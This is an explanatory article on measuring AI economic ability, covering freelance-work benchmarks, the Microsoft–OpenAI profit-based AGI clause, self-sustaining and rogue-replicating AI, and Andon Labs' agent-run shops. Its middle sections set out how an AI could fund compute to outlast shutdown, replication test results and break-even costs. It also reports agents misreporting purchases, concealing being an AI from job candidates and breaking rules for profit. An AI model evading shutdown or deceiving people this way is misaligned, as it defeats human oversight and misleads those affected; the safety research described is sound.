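Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Nilsson's fraction would include such a task as a success, so the 65% somewhat understates how much of Epoch's routine work AI can do. Newer models haven't changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for employees.

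Agents score higher on tests with more clear-cut answers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with outcomes a grader can verify, and the best agent passes 45.9% of them. Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that calls for judgement.

### Many small results instead of one large one

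A job-based score has one clear advantage over a tenfold test. A business can succeed because a celebrity happens to mention its product, and the final balance includes that luck. An agent that attempts 240 separate projects would have to be lucky many times over. If its true success rate is *p* and it attempts *n* similar, unrelated projects, the typical error in its measured rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

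For Fable 5, *p* is about 0.158 and *n* is 240, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Its true rate on work of this kind is therefore likely between 11% and 20%, clearly above the 2.5% of the first agents. The method can't separate agents with similar scores. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Scoring agents by dollars earned instead of projects completed brings back some of the luck. Half of the RLI projects cost $200 or less, but the most expensive cost over $10,000. A single $10,000 project makes up about 7% of the total value, as much as 50 typical projects. An agent that happens to succeed on it will score far better by dollars than by projects.

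The prices will also become a poorer guide to what the work is worth, because they are what clients paid before AI could do it. Clients won't keep paying $200 for a logo that costs $2 to generate. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

### A brief is half the job

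In all three tests, a client has already noticed a problem, decided that the work is worth doing, described it, set a price and gathered the files. Brand and Burnham point out that the AI gets a single prompt and hands in a single set of results, without the back-and-forth in which people usually find out what a client wants. They conclude that even a perfect score would show that AI can take over isolated tasks, not whole jobs. By that reasoning, an AI could do very well on the RLI or GDPval and still be unable to "hold down a job", the standard in *Beyond the Turing Test*.

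The RLI also excludes projects that involve talking to clients or waiting to see how well the work turned out, such as improving a website's search ranking, which can take months to change. These exclusions make the projects possible to grade, but they remove much of what a business owner does. The agent in Suleyman's test would have to bargain with factories, deal with customers and spend money on advertising before knowing whether it would work.

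The agents also risk no money. On the RLI, "dollars earned" is the total price of the projects that an agent completes, with nothing subtracted for computing or failed projects. Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 projects, worth $22,800 at the average price of $600. If it worked as a freelancer, took all 240 projects, spent its full budget of $150 on each and got paid only for acceptable work, it would spend $36,000 and lose $13,200. If it took only the 38 that it could do, it would spend $5,700 and make $17,100. In practice it would spend less than the full budget on many projects, but the comparison still holds. The difference between profit and loss comes from knowing which jobs to turn down, which the RLI doesn't test. Agents may be bad at this, since the Center for AI Safety found that the ones it tested tend to be overly optimistic about their own work.

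The RLI has a measure of savings called *autoflation*, which does include computing costs, but only for successes. It assumes the client uses the AI for each project it can complete for less than a person would charge, and hires a person for the rest. Take two projects that cost $200 and $800 with a human freelancer. If the AI completes the first for $20 and fails the second, the client pays $820 instead of $1,000, and autoflation is 18%. The calculation leaves out the cost of the failed attempt and the time someone spent finding out that it had failed.

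An AI could therefore pass a job test and fail a money test. It might write excellent software to any specification but spend its $100,000 on an app that nobody needs. It could sell its skills instead, but it would have to find clients, win their trust and agree on a price. Even a freelancer with plenty of work rarely turns $100,000 into $1 million in six months.

An agent could also make a profit while scoring close to zero on the RLI because it can't design a ring or animate an advertisement. If it notices that people want a certain ring, it could pay $200 for a design from one of the freelancers whose work the RLI uses as its standard, then sell 10,000 copies. Business owners routinely hire people for skills they lack themselves.

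## The $100 billion profit definition in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For several years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it the right to use OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. In 2023 they reportedly agreed on a test of profit, with a threshold of about $100 billion. Both companies stood to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the result, whereas Suleyman has no financial stake in his test.

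### Why a contract needed a test for AGI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to build AGI for everyone's benefit. It needed more money for computing, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. That July, OpenAI announced that it planned to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, because building a product would change its focus (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

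The limit to "pre-AGI" technologies became known as the *AGI clause*. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights, and control of the technology would return to OpenAI. Reuters thought this was probably an easy concession in 2019, when AGI seemed far off.

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. That definition is hard to apply to a real system. Reuters asks which people the system has to outperform, and how anyone could check this before businesses use it, especially if laws or ethical concerns slow its adoption.

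The vagueness mattered more as Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*).

### From a profit figure to an expert panel, and then to nothing

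The technology news site The Information revealed the profit test in December 2024. Its report, which Willison quotes, drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under the undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion according to the documents.

The $100 billion is a total over all years, although Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed it was annual. The words "only when" make the profit a necessary condition for AGI, which may not be sufficient. People often shorten the definition to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which is wrong on both points. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the sum as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people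 at most valuable work and also be able to earn the money.

Accounts conflict on what Microsoft would have lost under the 2023 agreement. Field (2026) writes in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that until October 2025, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. But Musk's lawyer said in court that the 2023 terms already gave Microsoft access to AGI, and The Information's source said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030.

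In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm. The two companies signed a new agreement, announced on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025). If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI came first, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end when the panel verified AGI. Reuters put that share at about 20%.

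The companies published neither the panel's members nor its criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged, but again did not give the definition. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the $100 billion condition still applied. Keeping it would have been odd because, according to GeekWire, the restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, which left no maximum profit to reach.

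On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced another set of terms. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but says that the revenue payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Field agreed, and added that the expert panel had also been dropped.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
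|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No procedure announced |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

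The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, according to GeekWire. If OpenAI still pays 20% of its sales, it will reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. The companies have in effect replaced AGI with two things an accountant can check, a date and a sum of money.

AGI may still matter in OpenAI's other contracts. Reuters cites a report that a large part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company no longer makes deals that end when AGI is achieved, because he expects that to happen soon.

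### Where the number came from

Investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm originally agreed to limit their profits, with anything above the limit going to the non-profit. Court documents call each investor's limit a *target redemption amount*. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 Microsoft memo put Microsoft's limit at $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it invested.

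The threshold came from a negotiation over returns and involved no theory of intelligence. If Microsoft had negotiated for 14 times its money instead of seven, a system would have had to be capable of earning almost twice as much to count as AGI.

Microsoft's target was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in just under four years. If the AGI threshold rose with it, a system that qualified one year could fall short the next without getting worse. It is unclear from the published reports whether the two were linked.

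The reported totals don't match either. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every investor's target. The $100 billion may cover only the earliest investors, but Microsoft's $92 billion would leave very little for the other early investors. "About $100 billion" is best treated as a rough figure from the press.

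### Able to earn it, or has earned it

The reported wording requires a system with the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have met the definition before earning them. To do so, it would have had to defend a forecast of those profits.

Such forecasts are easy to dispute. In October 2025 Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, above its $92 billion target, though OpenAI had yet to make an annual profit. OpenAI could have argued that investors already believed its systems could earn the money, and Microsoft could have replied that they were paying for future systems rather than current ones.

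The reports mention no deadline for earning the $100 billion, which makes the test much easier to pass, as it does for a tenfold test. A chatbot that earns a steady profit of $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years without any improvement. Read literally, the condition could cover almost any profitable product that stays on sale long enough.

Even with a deadline, profit is a poor guide to capability. Suppose an AI company sells $20 billion of services in a year and spends $15 billion, for a profit of $5 billion. The next year it releases a much better model, but a rival releases one that is just as good, so the company has to halve its prices. Customers use 50% more, which brings sales to $15 billion. The new model also costs more to train and run, so spending rises to $18 billion and the company loses $3 billion. It could have made more money by cutting its research and selling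 the old model for as long as customers would pay.

OpenAI's finances show the same gap between capability and profit. When the profit test became public in 2024, OpenAI was on track for roughly $4 billion in revenue that year, according to Thurrott, and was operating at a loss. The Decoder reported that OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Its models were far better by April 2026, but Field still described OpenAI and its competitors as burning through investors' cash.

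A very capable system might also make no profit because its owner gives it away. The columnist Matt Levine joked about this in 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes. In Levine's story, OpenAI pays its investors their capped return, parts ways with them and uses its superintelligence to solve all of humanity's problems, after which nobody needs Microsoft products.

### The case for a number

Putting a number in a contract still makes sense, because courts often settle disputes over financial accounts but have no established way to decide whether a machine is intelligent.

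Reuters compares the contract with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on the risk of a rare disaster in return for payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bond covered. The industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, a company that buys the maker of an experimental drug may promise an extra payment if the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

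The profit threshold also addressed Microsoft's fear that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. OpenAI couldn't cut off its largest investor just because a new model had done well in exams, since the model also had to be able to earn the investors' money back. Thurrott thought the clause clearly favoured Microsoft, and that the companies could have openly tied their deal to profits without bringing AGI into it. This criticism is fair, and the April 2026 terms, which cap the revenue share, are close to what he suggested.

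The reported test was hard to check because accounts show what a company has earned, not what its systems could earn. Both companies could also influence the result. OpenAI could raise its profits by spending less on research, and Microsoft could change OpenAI's costs through the prices it charged for computing. Requiring audited accounts to show that OpenAI had already earned $100 billion would have solved the first problem but not the second.

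### Nadella's alternative

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismisses AGI milestones of any kind. In a February 2025 podcast, he said a company claiming to have reached one was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder. His preferred sign of success was the world economy growing at 10% a year.

That is a far more demanding standard than $100 billion in profit. At 10% growth the world economy would double about every seven years, compared with roughly 23 years at 3%. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so even $100 billion of profit in a single year would equal less than 0.1% of output, and a company could pass the profit test without visibly affecting growth.

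Nadella's measure, economic growth, also includes benefits to customers and everyone else, which a company's profit leaves out. If competition lowers the price of AI and millions of businesses become more productive, growth should rise even if AI companies lose money.

However, growth would be a late signal, because a system might be able to do most jobs years before employers reorganised their work around it. Growth can also speed up for other reasons, such as a recovery from a recession, and the figures wouldn't show which company's AI was responsible. These weaknesses would matter especially to a judge who had to rule on whether Microsoft's licence had expired.

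Both companies also had a financial interest in the definition. While the clause was in force, a demanding standard protected Microsoft's rights, and an easy one would have helped OpenAI end its payments. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but that people hadn't really noticed and the world hadn't changed much. That claim would fail Nadella's growth standard. Both men may well have been sincere, but each favoured the standard that suited his company.

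### A company's profit and an agent's profit

OpenAI's profit depends on thousands of people who design its products, negotiate with customers, set prices and decide how much computing power to buy. Its AI helps with some of this work, but is mainly the product the company sells. In Suleyman's test, the agent has to make the business decisions itself.

Because of this difference, an AI company can profit from agents that fail. Suppose two shop owners each pay an AI company $2,000 to run an agent for six months. The first agent orders the wrong stock and loses $10,000, while the second finds a hit product and makes $900,000. The AI company's accounts show the same $2,000 from each owner, so they don't reveal which agent succeeded. If only the first owner renews for another year, the failing agent will bring the company more revenue than the successful one.

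Conversely, an agent could pass Suleyman's test using a model that its developer gives away, and the developer would earn nothing from the agent's success.

Company profit would be good evidence about agents only if agents managed the company, including its prices, contracts and spending. Even then, someone would have to separate what the agents added from what the company already had, such as its brand, customers and billions of dollars' worth of computing.

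## Earning money as a warning sign of self-sustaining AI

Safety researchers want to know whether an AI could be *self-sustaining*, meaning that it earns enough to pay for the computers it runs on and keeps running without its developer's support. This would take much less than $1 million.

A developer can normally stop an AI system by shutting down its servers or blocking the accounts that use it. Neither step would stop a copy that rents computers from somebody else, because people would have to find it and persuade the rental company to switch it off. The copy would owe rent every month, so the ability to earn money could help it keep running.

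The larger fear is *rogue replication*, in which AI systems copy themselves from machine to machine outside anyone's control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites 2024 work by the non-profit METR, describes a possible "point of no return" after which people could no longer restore oversight. This prediction concerns future systems that replicate reliably. An AI that only earns enough to cover its own running costs could be harmless.

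### From money to copies

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The paper defined this threat, which it called *autonomous replication and adaptation*, as an AI's ability to do four things without help: make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change its approach when a plan fails.

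An AI can meet this definition without stealing its own *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which make up the model itself. Someone might leak them, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Suppose someone downloads a published model, gives it tools and a month's rent, tells it to stay running for as long as it can, and walks away. To survive, the AI has to get through a chain of steps, and only some of them require it to earn:

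| Step | What the AI needs | Does it have to earn? |
|---|---|---|
| Get the weights | A published, leaked or stolen copy | No |
| Get money | Income, a gift or theft | Only without a gift or theft |
| Get computing | Rented or stolen machines | Only to rent |
| Run a copy | Technical skill | No |
| Persist | Rent every month, and new machines when people shut down the old ones | Yes, unless it has large savings or steals |

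An agent could also pay for each use of a model through a company's online service instead of running its own copy of the weights. That costs much less if the agent has little work to do, but the company can close the agent's account at any time.

### Tests of replication

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks chosen to be easier than surviving alone on the internet. The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts. All four found a password on a computer, but none set up a usable Bitcoin wallet. One agent, asked to make sure its own program would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have killed the program if the testers hadn't used a stand-in. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate, but warned that the results gave little assurance about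 the next generation of models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

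AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require completing several in a row without anyone noticing. The leading models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. Income may still be the main obstacle, however, because an AI that passes an identity check can receive money but still has to find someone willing to pay it.

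A high average can also hide a weak chain. Suppose an AI succeeds 90% of the time at getting money, 90% at getting computing, 40% at copying itself and 30% at persisting. Its average is 62.5%, but if the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10

These figures are invented, but they show how a score above 60% could go with a one-in-ten chance of success. But an AI with a one-in-ten chance per attempt would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if it could try 20 times. Its overall chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether its failures attract attention.

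Other researchers have focused on self-copying, which needs no income. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues had AI systems transfer their full weights and the software around them, so that a copy could run on a local network without internet access. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a scenario that tests whether an agent copies itself in response to an automated process that keeps shutting down its services.

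*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this evidence and rated autonomous replication "speculative". Under the review's scoring rules, that rating can result from conflicting studies. It counted Pan's study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate, and the original RepliBench paper as weak evidence that they can't yet. Neither study had an AI sustain itself through a realistic series of obstacles. The review came out in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025, so it may understate what current models can do.

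Better evidence will be hard to get because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. To show most convincingly that an AI can sustain itself, researchers would have to release it.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) comes closer to testing the money step. It describes programs that use Bitcoin to rent seedboxes (servers for sharing files) and copy themselves onto them. After a person starts the first program, only the economic settings that each copy inherits control the network. The researchers ran the programs on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale release. Such tests can't show whether real customers will pay, though they can reveal faults in the software.

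According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), past versions of two company safety policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, tracked autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. The criterion in Anthropic's policy, as Pan and colleagues quote it, was whether a model could make "meaningful progress" towards several things, including accumulating resources and surviving without human help. That wording makes money part of the warning sign but sets no amount. Both companies have since revised their documents, so the old wording doesn't show when either would act today.

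### The break-even sum

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for self-support as an inequality that can apply to a day, a week or any other period:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

For an AI that runs its own weights, the biggest cost is probably the chips. Cloud companies often rent out machines with eight Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. Running one of these machines for a year uses 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 chip-hours, which costs about $140,000 to $210,000 at $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

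Actual prices cover a wider range. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put a one-year contract at $2.35 per chip-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* cites a median near $3.39 for on-demand rental. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) lists one offer at $1.49 and an eight-chip Amazon machine at $47.757 an hour.

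| Offer | Price per chip-hour | Eight chips for a year | Income needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest listing | $1.49 | $104,000 | $286 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165,000 | $451 |
| Median on-demand price | $3.39 | $238,000 | $651 |
| Amazon machine | $5.97 | $418,000 | $1,146 |

The rise in contract prices alone added about $46,000 a year to the break-even income.

An agent may need more than eight chips, or far fewer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold 640 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes and wouldn't fit. If a very large model needed ten eight-chip machines, renting them at the contract price would cost about $1.65 million a year. But one set of machines can run many agents at once, and each could earn money.

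At the other extreme, Qu and colleagues cite the model MiniMax M2.5, which reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some set-ups, or $168 a week. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and reportedly earned about $200 in a week. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 a week left for other expenses. But the income figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's creator and covers a single week, and people may not keep paying for blog posts produced at that rate.

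The break-even income therefore ranges from under $10,000 a year to more than $1 million, depending on the model, and it falls whenever someone makes a capable model cheaper to run. An evaluator who set a fixed warning level of, say, $200,000 a year would miss a small, efficient system that breaks even at $10,000.

### Surviving without a tenfold return

An AI can support itself while failing Suleyman's test by a wide margin. Suppose an agent starts with $100,000 and earns $20,000 a month after paying for everything except its chips. At the contract price, the chips cost about $13,700 a month, leaving a surplus of $6,300. After six months the agent has about $138,000, a return multiple of 1.38 and far short of $1 million. It can still keep running for as long as its customers stay.

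The surplus could also pay for a copy. After a little over two months, the agent would have saved enough to rent a second machine for a month. If the copy earned as much as the original, the two could save for a third machine twice as fast. But the copies might soon compete for the same customers.

Seed capital makes self-support harder to test than this suggests. An agent with $100,000 and no income could pay for eight chips for about seven months at the contract price, or five months at the median on-demand price. At the contract price, it would still be running at the end of a six-month trial. A useful trial would have to run much longer than the starting money could last, or give the agent very little money to start with.

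Passing the tenfold test matters for safety even if the agent was lucky, because it can still use the money to rent hardware. An agent that turned $100,000 into $1 million with one lucky trade could rent eight chips for four to six years at the median and contract prices. A measure of skill would require the agent to repeat the trade.

Sceptics doubt that agents can earn enough to cover their costs. Qu and colleagues agree for now, and cite this as a reason why no fully self-sustaining agent existed as of April 2026. But they argue that an agent could sustain itself with one narrow line of business and savings to cover unprofitable months. Such a business can be fragile, however. Most of the existing attempts they describe rely on one source of income, usually a meme coin, which a change in a platform's rules could end.

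### Income that a legal test leaves out

Suleyman's January 2026 wording counts only legal income, but a safety evaluator has to consider illegal income too. Kinniment and colleagues count both freelance work and cybercrime as ways to make money, because either would pay for computers.

An agent might turn to crime without anyone intending it. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise revenue could discover that illicit work pays better, and drift towards it. Agents have already broken rules in simulated businesses when they were scored on profit. Qu and colleagues expect that training models to respect the law will reduce this risk but not remove it.

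Tests can also underestimate a model that has been trained to refuse unethical tasks. The 2023 agents often refused such tasks, so the testers replaced the refusals with agreement to measure ability rather than willingness. In one run, the agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. If testers let a model refuse dishonest work, it may earn less in the test than it would for someone who retrained it to stop refusing.

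A test that allows only legal work gives a minimum for what an AI could earn. How much more it could earn through crime is unclear, because victims complain, payment companies freeze accounts and the police investigate. A fraud that brings in twice as much as honest work is worth less if it gets the AI shut down in a month. For an AI that has to survive for years, the true figure could therefore be close to the minimum.

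Legal and illicit income are also hard to separate for an AI operating on its own. Without a person to sign on its behalf, it might have to impersonate someone to get paid for honest work. A test in which a person provides the bank account removes this problem, so it makes legal income look easier to earn than it would be for an AI without human help.

### When money is not the obstacle

An AI that could steal would not need to earn money. It might take money, or it might break into computers and run there without paying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* covers the second route and suggests that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. An AI could spread this way and still score zero on every test of earning money.

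An AI might not have to leave the company that built it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. If agents did this on the company's own computers, the company would pay to run them.

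Even an AI with enough money might not be able to rent chips. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that all the chips available for rent on demand had sold out. One speculative scenario, a rogue replication timeline based on *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 rogue AIs running by November 2026, 70% of them seeking income. If each rented its own eight-chip machine at the contract price, the total bill would be about $16.5 billion a year. If 50 of them shared each machine, the bill would fall to about $330 million, but they would still have to find 2,000 available machines.

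People could detect an AI and shut it down before it ran out of money. Qu and colleagues note that even an agent with plenty of money stops if it depends on one host and the host switches it off. To last, a group of copies has to start new ones faster than people shut down the old ones.

Shutdowns also raise the income an AI needs to survive. At the contract price, eight chips cost about $3,200 a week. Suppose each shutdown costs the AI $6,000 in prepaid rent and set-up work. One shutdown every four weeks raises the weekly break-even income to $4,700, and one every week raises it to $9,200, nearly three times the rent. To earn the extra money, the AI would have to deal with more customers and payment companies, any of which might report it.

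Qu and colleagues reply that cloud companies and governments can make self-sustaining agents rarer but can't rule them out, because agents can spread across providers and countries. Even rare systems can do a lot of damage, they argue, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. The comparison is weaker for a model that needs eight data-centre chips than for small programs like the self-copying servers, which can run almost anywhere. There are far fewer places to hide such a model, at least until much smaller models can do the same work.

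## How AI-run shops and cafés have done

Nearly all the evidence on whether an agent can run a shop at a profit comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund. Its main business is testing new models for AI companies before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Since 2025 it has put agents in charge of office vending machines, a boutique and a café, with real money and paying customers. The vending machines reportedly became profitable, but the boutique and the café have lost most of the money they started with.

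### The office vending machines

The first machine, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

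Andon Labs had previously tested models in a simulated vending business. The real shop had real customers, but Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. Andon Labs' staff also restocked the fridge, but they charged Claudius by the hour, so this help counted as a cost.

Claudius still lost money, so its return multiple was less than 1. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, but Claudius only replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free. Its net worth fell fastest after employees started a craze for tungsten cubes, because it bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost.

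Employees also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned offering a 25% employee discount in a shop where 99% of customers were employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. It expected better instructions and tools to fix many of the mistakes, and later results suggest it was at least partly right. Observer reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs updated the system and added two more agents, a merchandise designer called Clothius and a chief executive called Seymour Cash. The business then became profitable and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Andon Labs also has machines at OpenAI and xAI.

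Petersson said in June 2026 that the first machine had done so well after six months that it was getting boring. A year on, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Neither account gives a profit figure, and Petersson is describing his own company's product. The engineers who redesigned the system also deserve some of the credit. A fridge in another company's office, with customers a few steps away, is also about the easiest shop to run.

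A few months before the boutique opened, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a Claudius machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The journalists talked it into giving snacks away, which Saporiti, writing in Il Sole 24 Ore, calls "a sort of socialist revolution", and the trial made no profit.

Andon Labs' agents may have become harder to fool since then. In 2026 about 25 Fortune journalists tested one called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. According to Lichtenberg, one editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead to get Vendo to treat a request as official, and Vendo still refused. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

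### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave its next shopkeeper, an agent called Luna that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test. Luna could also use the internet and pay with a company card, and its instructions were to set up a shop and run it profitably.

Luna designed the brand, found contractors on Yelp, commissioned a mural and stocked the shelves with books, candles, prints, games and snacks. It advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and interviewed candidates by phone. It didn't always mention that it was an AI, saying that doing so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", according to Observer. It hired two full-time workers according to Observer, or three according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't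 Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna introduced itself to reporters as the shop's owner but also said that the business belongs entirely to Andon Labs. Andon Labs holds the lease, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so it acts as a human proxy, much as Suleyman's rules allow.

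Andon Labs does more than sign, however. According to Luna, large purchases, policy changes and new opening hours need approval from a "board" of company staff. One board member, Leah Stamm, has also intervened in small ways. She told Luna to stop deferring so many decisions on prices and stock. When she questioned why it kept reordering bottled water, Luna cancelled the order and offered free tap water instead.

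The staff corrected Luna too. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one of them told The New York Times, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times in the first four months, and each time Luna replied with something like "no worries".

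One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which at times kept the shop closed for hours. Luna had already written an attendance policy but lost track of it. For months, it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. In August, Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

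Luna was too quick to fill the vacancy. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and might not have been qualified, Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*.

### Does the $100,000 cover the rent?

Soon after the store opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After about four months the store was down $62,000, according to a Times report cited by Entrepreneur. That leaves $38,000 of the initial $100,000, a return multiple of 0.38. If the $62,000 counts only the fall in cash, the true multiple is slightly higher, because the unsold candles have some value.

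The rent could make a much bigger difference. Four months' rent is $30,000, and if Andon Labs paid that separately, the full-cost loss would be $92,000 and the multiple would be 0.08.

The press reports don't break the loss down, but two statements by Luna suggest that the shop pays its own rent. Luna told Sherwood News that the margin on its goods has to cover rent and operating costs. It also estimated operating costs of about $14,300 a month, according to Observer. Subtracting rent leaves $6,800, roughly the wages of two full-time workers at $20 an hour, so the estimate appears to cover rent and wages, with little or nothing for stock. Neither statement is conclusive, because Luna has made other kinds of bookkeeping mistakes.

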